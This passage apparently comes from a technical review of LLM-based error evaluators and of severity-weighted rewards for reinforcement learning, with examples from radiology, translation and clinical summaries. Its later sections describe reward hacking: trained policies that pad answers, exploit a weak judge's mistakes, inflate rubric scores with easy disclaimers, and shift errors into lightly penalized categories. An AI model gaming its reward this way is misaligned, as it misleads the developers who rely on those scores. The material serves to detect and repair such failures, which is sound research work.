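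The errors a model lists may not explain its overall rating. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) prompted three open models in the same style, edited the error lists, and had the models rate the texts again with the edited lists in place. Raising every severity by one level changed the rating in only 13% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Adding an error of maximum severity that covered the whole text changed it in 19% to 71% of cases.

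A model may be right to ignore a false entry in the error list, since it can still see the text. But if its rating barely depends on the list, the list can't be read as the reason for the rating. Calculating the score from the list, as TIGERScore does, ensures that the score depends on the list, but the list can still be wrong.

### Evaluators for radiology reports

Radiology has several trained evaluators, partly because its reports are short and have human references. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Some pairs were unrelated reports, others were real reports with sentences removed or findings altered, and others included the output of a report-writing model. GREEN counts errors in six categories, such as false findings, missing findings and wrong locations, and separates clinically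 significant errors from insignificant ones. Its score is

matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

so a report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.8, whatever the error is.

On the 200 report pairs in ReXVal, GREEN's total error count had a tau of 0.79 with the radiologists' counts, close to the 0.81 between radiologists, while its score had a tau of only 0.63. But when two radiologists chose the better of two reports, the score matched their choice slightly more often than the count did (62% against 57%). The intervals overlap widely, so this does not show which measure is better.

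Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for *RadReason*, which counts errors in the same six categories and gives a reason for each count. GPT-4 planted errors in 1,000 real reports to produce 3,968 training examples. For each category, the model's reward is

*r* = exp(−(*p* − *g*)² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.5

where *p* is the predicted count and *g* the correct one. An exact count earns 1, a count that is off by one earns about 0.14, and one that is off by two earns almost nothing. Training also gives extra weight to the categories where the model is doing worst. RadReason's total had a tau of 0.73 on ReXVal, compared with 0.50 for ordinary training on the same kind of examples. It does not grade severity.

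*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li et al., June 2026) tested judges on finding and grading the differences between paired chest X-ray reports. It used 400 pairs from the ReEvalMed benchmark. Half the pairs differ by a clinically significant error and half by a harmless change, such as a synonym. The judges either did both tasks in one request, or found the differences first and graded each in a separate request.

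| Evaluator | Significant errors recognized | Harmless changes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one request | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1, separate requests | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one request | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, separate requests | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| MedGemma 4B before training | 49.0% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma 4B after training | 75.5% | 80.0% |

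Most prompted judges called harmless rewording significant. Separating the two steps helped GPT-5.1 but hurt Claude, so it doesn't work for every model. Untrained MedGemma, a small medical model, could fail both halves because a judge gets no credit for either if it lists no differences.

To train MedGemma, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one significant error and one harmless change for each of 2,000 real reports. A clinician approved 93% of a sample of 400 pairs. The researchers first trained MedGemma to reproduce the correct annotations, then to prefer each correct severity label to the opposite one. The second step raised the share of significant errors it recognized from 60.5% to 75.5%, but lowered the share of harmless changes it recognized from 93% to 80%. CRIMSON's released model did about as well, at 75% and 80.5%.

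The result for trained MedGemma may be too favourable because Claude derived the rules for planting errors from the benchmark's own test examples. The researchers prohibited copying or paraphrasing those examples, but the training data still reflected the benchmark's criteria for what is significant.

### Finding, typing and grading errors

The correlations below come from different datasets, so they don't rank the evaluators.

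| Evaluator | Tested on | Kendall's tau with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| SEScore | Translation; data descriptions | 0.11–0.27; 0.40 |
| SEScore2 | Text translation; speech translation; data descriptions; dialogue | 0.24–0.31; 0.46; 0.18; 0.23 |
| InstructScore | Translation; data descriptions; image captions; dialogue | 0.40; 0.40; 0.30; 0.26 |
| TIGERScore | Summaries; translation; data descriptions; stories | 0.31; 0.37; 0.36; 0.35 |
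| OpeNLGauge ensemble | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.58 |
| GREEN, error count | Chest X-ray reports | 0.79 |
| RadReason, error count | Chest X-ray reports | 0.73 |

A high correlation also doesn't show that the evaluator's list of errors is right. Under weights of 1/5/25, X has 33 penalty points. An evaluator would give X the same total if it marked five harmless phrases and graded one as critical, one as major and three as minor.

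In translation, models now mark where major errors occur nearly as consistently as people do, but not minor ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's major errors overlapped with human annotators' at an F1 of 0.43, close to the 0.45 between annotators. For minor errors, the F1 was 0.17 between the model and annotators, and 0.33 between annotators.

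**Typing** an error means choosing its category. GREEN had a tau of 0.79 for total errors, but its accuracy was only 34% for significant false findings and 38% for missing ones. It was trained on annotations from GPT-4, which scored 32% and 40%, so more training on the same labels would probably not help much. RadReason's tau was 0.65 for false findings but 0.19 for comparisons with an earlier scan that do not appear in the reference.

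**Grading** an error means judging its severity. GREEN's results on ReEvalMed are no better than guessing, although its total error count agreed with radiologists' counts almost as well as the radiologists agreed with one another. But ReEvalMed does not completely isolate grading, because a judge that misses the planted error still gets credit if it labels some other difference significant.

### Common faults in trained evaluators

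Trained evaluators often report errors in clean text. Jiang and colleagues ran the larger TIGERScore model on reference outputs, which should contain few errors. It deducted points from only 5.5% of the long answers, but from 52% of the summaries, 79% of the translations and 75% of the solutions to maths problems. Some reference summaries contain unsupported statements, but real errors are unlikely to explain the deductions from the maths solutions. An evaluator needs clean and harmlessly reworded texts in its training data, as in the balanced set that Lu and colleagues built.

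Planted errors can differ from the ones models make. TIGERScore compared training on real outputs, planted errors and a mixture of both. Training on the mixture gave an average correlation about 20% higher than training on real outputs alone and 31% higher than training on planted errors alone. Planted errors can therefore help fill gaps, such as rare categories, but are a poor substitute for real outputs.

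Penalties may not match the explanations given with them. In one of RadReason's published examples, the explanation lists two missing findings (an improvement in fluid on the lungs and a remaining opacity), but the error count is one. Training did little to prevent this because the reward for reasoning depends only on whether the model discusses all six categories. The count has its own reward, and no reward depends on whether the count matches the explanation.

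The score can also depend too heavily on how many errors the evaluator reports, a problem Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in TIGERScore. A short answer that is entirely wrong may be marked with one error and lose at most 5 points, while a long, mostly correct answer with six 1-point errors loses 6.

### Validating a new evaluator

The following procedure tests finding, typing and grading separately.

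1. **Collect real outputs of the intended kind and length.** Two people should annotate them independently, and nobody should use these texts to write prompts or planting rules. Existing results transfer poorly to longer texts, because the tests above used mostly short ones and TIGERScore's training limited each example to 1,024 tokens. Subject matter counts too. On 15 pairs of abdominal scan reports with about nine significant errors each, GREEN's count was off by five on average until its developers added other kinds of scan to its training.
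2. **Run the evaluator on clean texts.** Half should be harmless rewordings of the source or reference. Report how often it marks an error and how many points it deducts.
3. **Measure finding.** Report the share of human-marked errors that the evaluator finds, at each severity level, and the share of its own marks that are real. A person should check the marks that match no annotation, because annotators miss errors too. In the translation study *Beyond Prompts*, the exact ranking of evaluators changed with the definition of a matching span, so it is worth reporting both a strict and a lenient match.
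4. **Measure typing and grading on the matched errors only.** Use two tables, one of the evaluator's categories against the human ones and one of the severity levels, and compare both with the agreement between the two annotators. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a single overlap measure that gives partial credit for the right span with the wrong severity. It is a convenient summary, but it can't show whether a low score comes from poor finding or poor grading.
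5. **Change one thing at a time.** If an editor corrects the dose in X, the dose error should disappear from the list and the other entries should stay the same. If the editor adds an accurate paragraph, no new errors should appear. Removing an important fact tests for omissions, which model judges often miss.
6. **Compare the total with simple alternatives.** These should include the length of the text and an unweighted count of the same errors. If either agrees with human scores as well as the weighted total does, the correlation is no evidence that the evaluator grades severity correctly.

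## Turning typed errors into a training reward

During training, the policy (the model being trained) changes its writing to raise its reward. A scoring rule that ranks finished texts sensibly in an evaluation can therefore still make answers longer or less informative when a developer uses it as a reward.

Wu and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023, using a method they called fine-grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained T5-large, which is small by current standards, so its scores are of historical interest only. The experiment still shows how changing the reward weights affected each type of error.

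### Three error types, three reward models

The dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, pairs each ambiguous factual question with passages that contain the answer. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then marked the errors in the model's answers to about 2,800 other questions, and the team trained one reward model for each type of error.

| Error type | Unit | Output of the reward model | Weight |
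|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if faulty | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if faulty | 0.5 |
| Incomplete information | Whole answer | A number, higher for more complete answers | 0.3 |

Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) contained one. The team therefore assigned rewards to these units instead of the marked spans.

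Workers checked facts only in text that they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. This saved work and prevented one span from being counted twice, but it left false statements unlabelled if they were also irrelevant. The factual reward model therefore learned nothing from sentences marked only for relevance, and its scores for such sentences during the language model's training were extrapolations.

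The reward for each token *t* combines the three models:

*r*ₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ [*t* = *T*ₖⱼ] · *w*ₖ · *R*ₖ(*x*, *y*, *j*) − *β* log(*P*ₜ / *P*⁰ₜ)

*R*ₖ(*x*, *y*, *j*) is the output of reward model *k* for segment *j* of answer *y* to question *x*, and *w*ₖ is that model's weight. The square bracket equals 1 if *t* is the last token of the segment and 0 otherwise, so the policy receives each reward at the end of the segment. In the last term, *P*ₜ and *P*⁰ₜ are the probabilities that the policy and the original model assign to token *t*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

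The reward models made many mistakes. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. A single reward model trained on overall preferences picked the answer that workers preferred in only 57.2% of pairs.

### What human readers found

Workers compared the trained policies on 200 test questions. They found fewer factual and relevance errors after fine-grained training than after training on overall preferences. They also judged the answers from fine-grained training more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest.

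Overall quality differed less. Workers preferred the fine-grained answer in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 200 questions.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages without toxic language. Toxicity was the only type of error, so the experiment tested the effect of more frequent rewards alone. Scoring each sentence instead of the whole output lowered the average worst-case toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081. The outputs had at most 48 tokens, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for long texts.

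### Why longer answers earn more

Suppose the factual reward model has a probability *p* of marking a sentence faulty. The sentence's average reward, before weighting, is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

The expected reward for a sentence is positive whenever *p*, the probability that it is marked faulty, is below one half, so adding such a sentence raises the total reward on average. If 90% of sentences pass, each adds an average of 0.8 points. A ten-sentence answer then scores 8 points on average with one error, and a 20-sentence answer scores 16 with two.

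Summary X shows how badly an unweighted factual reward can work. If X had 12 sentences, three would contain factual errors (the two wrong doses and the invented drive), and the reward would be 9 − 3 = 6. Adding six accurate but useless sentences would double the reward to 12 without correcting the dangerous dose.

The relevance reward should discourage such padding, but its weight is too low to do so reliably. An accurate but irrelevant sentence without a comma loses 0.3 points for relevance and gains 0.5 for accuracy. Only irrelevant sentences with two or more sub-sentences lose more than they gain from being accurate, assuming the reward models classify them correctly.

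Changing the relevance weight affected length as this arithmetic predicts. The percentages in the next two tables are the share of text that the reward models classed as clean. They measure how well the policy satisfied its rewards, and readers might judge the text differently.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Clean for relevance | Clean for facts | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
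| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

When Wu and colleagues changed only the relevance weight, the other two scores also changed. A higher weight made the policy answer directly and use less of the passages. Its answers were shorter and gave less background, but they contained more factual errors because copying from a passage is a safe way to be accurate.

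Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects, measured here on a different set of questions.

| Reward removed | Average length | Clean for relevance | Clean for facts | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 |
| Relevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 |
| Facts | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 |
| Completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 |

The policy copied long stretches of the passages when it was trained without the relevance reward. When the factual reward was removed instead, it answered from memory and invented details, so the share of error-free sentences fell from 73.5% before reinforcement learning to 64.0%.

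The toxicity experiment used a reward that avoids the length problem. The reward for each sentence was the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it. These differences add up to the starting score minus the final one, so a harmless extra sentence adds nothing to the total. A similar reward for factual accuracy could give 0 for a sentence without errors and −1 for a faulty one. Like any score that only subtracts, it would need a strong penalty for omissions.

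Training a new policy for every set of weights takes a lot of computation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, reused QA-FEEDBACK without reinforcement learning. They trained the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and used a second reward, such as factuality, to adjust how strongly the policy should favour the preferred answer. This produced policies with a range of priorities using about a third of the computation that reinforcement learning needed.

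### Severity maps in translation

Fine-grained RLHF gives every factual error the same penalty. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) made the reward depend on each error's severity. xCOMET, an automatic evaluator, marked error spans in each translation as minor, major or critical. A severity map then converted each label into a reward for every token in the span.

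The team compared five maps on English–French translation with NLLB, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The last column gives COMET, an automatic quality score (higher is better). Supervised training alone scored 86.01.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Gradual, positive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Gradual, negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
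| Steep, positive | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |

The standard MQM weights did no better than supervised training, while the gradual positive map gained more than a point. Ramos and colleagues attribute the gain to smooth steps between rewards, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gradual negative map also has smooth steps and gained nothing. Positive rewards are not enough either, since the steep positive map did worst.

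The maps also differ in where the largest gap falls. On the winning map, the reward drops by 4 points from a correct token to a minor error, but by only 1 from a major error to a critical one. Under MQM, those drops are 1 and 20. A cleaner test would compare the winning map with one that scores the same four categories 0, −4, −6 and −7, which keeps the gaps but doesn't reward producing more tokens.

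These results come from one model and one language pair, and the automatic measures conflict. The winning map raised COMET but lowered a score for character overlap with the reference translation from 67.6 to 60.1. The other four maps lowered the overlap score by a similar amount.

Human ratings offer some support for rewarding individual tokens. Two professional translators rated 200 short English–German translations and found no clear difference between training with token-level rewards using the gradual map and training with a single reward per translation. In a second test with longer passages and a 7-billion-parameter model, training with token-level rewards produced translations that scored 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the advantage was greatest for the longest passages.

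### Why good evaluation weights can be poor training weights

The winning map would make a strange evaluation scheme. Its penalties relative to a correct token are 4, 6 and 7, or 1, 1.5 and 1.75 when scaled so that a minor error counts as 1. If those weights were applied to whole errors, X would get 6.25 penalty points and Y would get 11, so X would rank higher even though it contains a potentially fatal dose and Y has no critical errors.

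Steep weights suit evaluation better than training, partly because of the way many training algorithms rescale rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

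Suppose a group has four answers, one with no errors and three with one error each. The table shows their advantages under three sets of weights.

| Weights | No error | One minor error | One major error | One critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5/25 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.24 | −1.47 |
| 1/2/3 | 1.16 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −1.16 |
| 4/6/7 | 1.37 | 0.08 | −0.57 | −0.89 |

With weights of 1/5/25 for minor, major and critical errors, the critical error lowers the average reward so much that training would make the answer with a major error more probable. The clean answer is also rewarded barely more than the one with a minor error. With flatter weights, the policy learns less about critical errors but more about minor and major ones.

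In a group of two answers, the size of the penalty does not affect the advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and 0.71. An answer with a critical error would therefore receive the same advantage as one with a minor error if the other answer in its group had no errors.

Evaluator mistakes are a second reason. Suppose the evaluator wrongly marks 1% of clean tokens as critical errors. Under MQM weights, the false penalties average 0.25 points per token, the same as if it had marked a quarter of clean tokens as minor errors. Under the gradual map, the false penalties are the same as if it had marked fewer than 2% of clean tokens as minor errors. An evaluator accurate enough to rank systems over thousands of texts may be too noisy to guide training with steep weights.

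Rare errors cause a third problem. If a policy makes a critical error in one answer out of 500 and the algorithm samples eight answers per prompt, about 98% of the groups of eight contain no critical error. In those groups, the weight on critical errors has no effect, however large it is. Training on prompts that often provoke critical errors would help more than raising the weight.

### Severity weights in medical training

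Several recent experiments use severity or importance weights to train medical models. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write chest X-ray reports. Part of its reward covers the "impression", the section that states the diagnosis:

*r* = Σ *w*_c (*TP*_c − *FN*_c − *FP*_c)

For each condition *c*, *TP* is 1 if the report correctly mentions the condition, *FN* is 1 if it misses the condition, and *FP* is 1 if it falsely mentions the condition. Otherwise, each is 0. The weight *w*_c is larger for dangerous conditions such as pneumothorax. Removing this reward lowered the accuracy of the reported conditions, measured by F1, from 0.394 to 0.368. But Du and colleagues removed the whole reward instead of setting the weights equal, so the result does not show whether severity weighting helped.

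The weights may not change what the model reports. Suppose a condition has weight *w* and probability *q* of being present. The average reward is *qw* − (1 − *q*)*w* for mentioning it and −*qw* for leaving it out, so mentioning it is better when *q* exceeds one third, whatever the weight. A larger weight on pneumothorax gives it more influence on training, but does not lower the probability at which mentioning it is better. If the penalty for missing it were four times the penalty for a false alarm, that threshold would fall to one sixth.

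*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes using GRPO to train clinical summarization with two rewards, one for how many of a summary's claims the source supports and one for how many of the required claims the summary includes. Both measures improved on two benchmarks, and an evaluation by GPT-5 also found fewer omissions and hallucinations. The rewards don't weight errors by severity, so these results are not evidence for or against doing so.

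*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments, on a medical model with 235 billion parameters. The developers combined a reward for useful answers with a penalty for unsupported claims. They grouped claims that repeated one another and weighted each group by its importance in the answer. The penalty was the weighted share of claims that a search-based checker refuted or could not confirm.

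The strength of the penalty depends on the quality of the answer:

*R* = *R*_task + *λ*(*R*_task) · *R*_fact

*R*_task is the reward for usefulness and *R*_fact is the penalty, from −1 to 0. The multiplier *λ* is close to 0 when *R*_task is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. The policy therefore learns to give useful answers before the full penalty for false ones applies.

From the same starting point, training without a factual penalty raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. A fixed penalty lowered the rate but also greatly lowered the HealthBench score. The variable penalty lowered the rate to about 3.5% and kept the HealthBench score near 0.665, compared with 0.68 without a penalty.

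The final model shows a similar trade-off. The factual penalty lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%, but the HealthBench score also fell, from 66.2 to 65.1. The developers introduced the claim weights and the variable multiplier together, so their separate effects are unknown.

The formula has two drawbacks. If a fifth of an answer's claims by weight are unsupported, the total reward is about 0.75 whether *R*_task is 0.75 or 0.95, so the policy gains nothing from making the answer more useful unless it also fixes the claims. And when *R*_task is low, a dangerous statement barely reduces the total reward.

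The claim weights also measure how closely a claim resembles the sentences in the answer, not how much harm it could do, so a wrong methotrexate dose might weigh no more than a wrong date. To save time, the system reuses verdicts on similar claims, and the developers acknowledge that it may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent.

For consultations with several turns, Baichuan-M3 uses a different penalty that does depend on the type of fault. Each turn receives the reward for the whole consultation, multiplied by about 0.1 for a severe fault and 0.9 for a mild one. If a turn has several faults, only the most severe counts. The developers give repeating a question as their example of a severe fault and stiff phrasing as a mild one, so severity here reflects the effect on usability rather than harm.

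A turn's advantage is the difference between its penalized reward and the group's average reward without penalties, divided by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, then in a consultation that earned 0.8, a turn without faults has an advantage of 2, one with a mild fault 1.2 and one with a severe fault −5.2. Training still encourages the mildly faulty turn, but less strongly. In the developers' tests, this method reduced repetition without disrupting the consultation's logic. A penalty on the whole consultation also reduced repetition, but it made the questioning much less coherent.

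### Learned and changing weights

Developers can also have a model set the weights. Rubric rewards usually add up weighted scores for each criterion, as Shan and Shao (2026) describe in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to pick the more important criterion in every pair, then calculates weights from those choices.

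These weights improved agreement with human or model preferences by at most 5.79% over equal weights. Training with them raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers, by 40.87% over the original model, compared with 14.12% for training with equal weights. The paper warns that the weighting model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare.

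Maximizing a weighted average of scores can't reach some compromises, whatever the weights are. Suppose one policy scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for completeness, a second scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for completeness, and a third scores 0.45 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy's weighted average is always 0.45, while at least one of the other two gets 0.5 or more. The third policy would therefore never be selected, although many users would prefer it.

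In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward during training. One of their methods raises the reward when the policy reaches a combination of scores that no earlier version matched. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and answers became shorter. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

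Another approach gives more weight to whatever the policy has not yet learned. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean within the current batch of answers, so a reward that barely varies between answers receives little weight. With GRPO, this raised accuracy at using software tools from 32.55% to 33.53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

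This rule is risky for severe errors because they are usually rare. If 99% of answers avoid critical errors and half avoid wordy phrasing, the rule would give the style reward about ten times the weight of the safety reward. He and colleagues let users multiply the automatic weights by fixed priorities, but a developer would need to set the safety priority to about ten just to make the two weights equal.

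A limit on the adjustment reduces this risk. *RuACT* (2026) tests a rule that multiplies the weight of each criterion by

1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of sampled answers that satisfy it. The multiplier is 1.5 when half the answers pass and 1 when all or none do. A minor criterion with a weight of 1 could therefore never outweigh a major one with a weight of 5.

*MetaRubric* (2026) builds severity into the adjustment. Each criterion belongs to one of four classes, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and starts with the weight of its class. Training then raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy still fails, within limits meant to preserve the original priorities. A separate grading pass measures those failures, so the training reward does not determine its own weights. Pooling similar criteria is sensible because any single criterion applies to too few prompts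 for a reliable estimate of its error rate.

Weights of any kind may fail if one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues found that a policy often pursues the easier reward even when the harder one has a larger weight. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In their experiments on tasks such as maths, this improved performance on the harder goal more than raising its weight did.

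For clinic summaries, a developer could give credit for style and extra detail only if the summary has no critical error. This resembles the evaluation rule that fails any text with a critical error, and it prevents good style from compensating for a wrong dose. However, the policy must already produce some summaries without critical errors. If every summary in a sampled group contains one, none receives the credit, and the policy learns nothing about style from that group.

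## Detecting failures that move into lightly penalized categories

Training lowers a policy's penalties through whatever change is easiest to learn, and that change may add errors that are penalized lightly or not at all. Suppose a developer penalizes clinic summaries only for contradicting the patient record. The policy could learn to copy each dose correctly or to leave doses out. Either change would remove a wrong methotrexate dose from a summary and earn the same reward.

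### Three causes

A shift like this can have three causes, each with a different repair.

- **A missing category.** The scheme has no category for the fault. For example, a scheme that covers only facts would ignore a correct dose in the middle of a 70-word sentence.
- **Too little weight.** The scheme covers the fault, but the policy gains more elsewhere than it loses. In the fine-grained RLHF experiment, for instance, an accurate but irrelevant sentence could still raise the total reward.
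- **A judge that misapplies the scheme.** The scheme requires the penicillin allergy, and the judge accepts "allergies reviewed".

A developer can tell them apart by grading the same answers, from before and after training, in different ways.

| Check | Result after training | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge applies the same scheme | The training judge's score rises, but the stronger judge's does not | Misapplied scheme |
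| A stronger judge scores each category separately | The total rises while one category gets worse | Too little weight |
| Readers compare the answers without the scheme | They prefer the old answers for a reason that no category covers | Missing category |

### When the judge makes mistakes

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

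Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

Before training, the GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. A judge's accuracy on the untrained model's answers is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy during training, when the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors.

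The mistakes were of three kinds, in similar proportions for both judges:

- crediting a criterion when the answer met only part of it (36%);
- crediting something the answer implied but did not state (35%);
- accepting a related topic or concept in place of the required one (29%).

Splitting "names the drug and its dose" into two criteria should reduce mistakes of the first kind.

A stronger judge is the obvious remedy, but it costs more because it has to grade every sampled answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a cheaper way to decide when to stop. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures how much less probable those answers become without the rubric:

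Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. As Δ approaches 0, the policy writes much the same without the rubric in its prompt as with it. In all four main runs, Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other and had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. The method needs no outside judge, but it measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal a category that the rubric lacks.

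### When the rubric leaves things out

Even training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not prevent the shift. The three-model panel chose the trained medical model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
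| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In the comparison without rubrics, the judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This probably made the reversal larger, although few doctors would object to those instructions.

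Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, and absence criteria carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The largest gains were on criteria that look easy to meet. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements carried almost six times as much weight but rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

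Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the percentage of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). A developer who tracked only that percentage could miss the extra errors.

This evidence is only correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the balance of criteria, so they can't say that the shortage of absence criteria caused the decline. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same prompts with more absence criteria, or with more weight on the existing ones. Ratings fell less on HealthBench questions, where presence criteria carry less of the weight. But the model had trained on the original rubrics, so the smaller drop doesn't show that a better balance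 would have helped.

### When easy criteria make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a September study of medical consultations, attributes much of the damage to adding up scores across criteria, which lets a policy miss the most important decision and recover the points with easy advice.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose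 text.

The remedy, ProRubric, divides each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a group has two criteria worth 1 point each. The policy mentions fluids in 90% of answers and calls for emergency help in 20%, independently of each other. In an ordinary sum, raising either rate by one percentage point adds 0.01 points on average. With grouping, an answer earns the 2 points only if it meets both criteria. The same increase then adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.004 points for fluids and 2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.018 for emergency help, so the policy gains more by improving on the criterion it usually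 misses.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Ordinary sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so summing credit across individual criteria was part of the problem. But more than 60% of the loss remained even with ProRubric, and missing criteria could have caused much of it. ProRubric still sums credit across groups, and the model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

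ProRubric requires a model to regroup every rubric once before training. The study did not measure whether ProRubric changes the resources needed for judging. On ResearchQA, a research-question benchmark that rewards breadth, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the ordinary sum scored 62.9.

Supervised training on example answers released with the rubrics, a simpler method than ProRubric, scored higher on appropriateness (66.3) and about the same on HealthBench. However, it lowered accuracy on a medical exam by 5.7 points, compared with 0.1 for ProRubric.

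### Rebalancing the categories

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tracked the score for each category separately while training Qwen3-4B on chat rubrics. The total score kept rising while the score on conciseness criteria fell. Categories with rising scores had much more weight than those that stalled or declined, as one would expect if low weight caused the stalls and declines.

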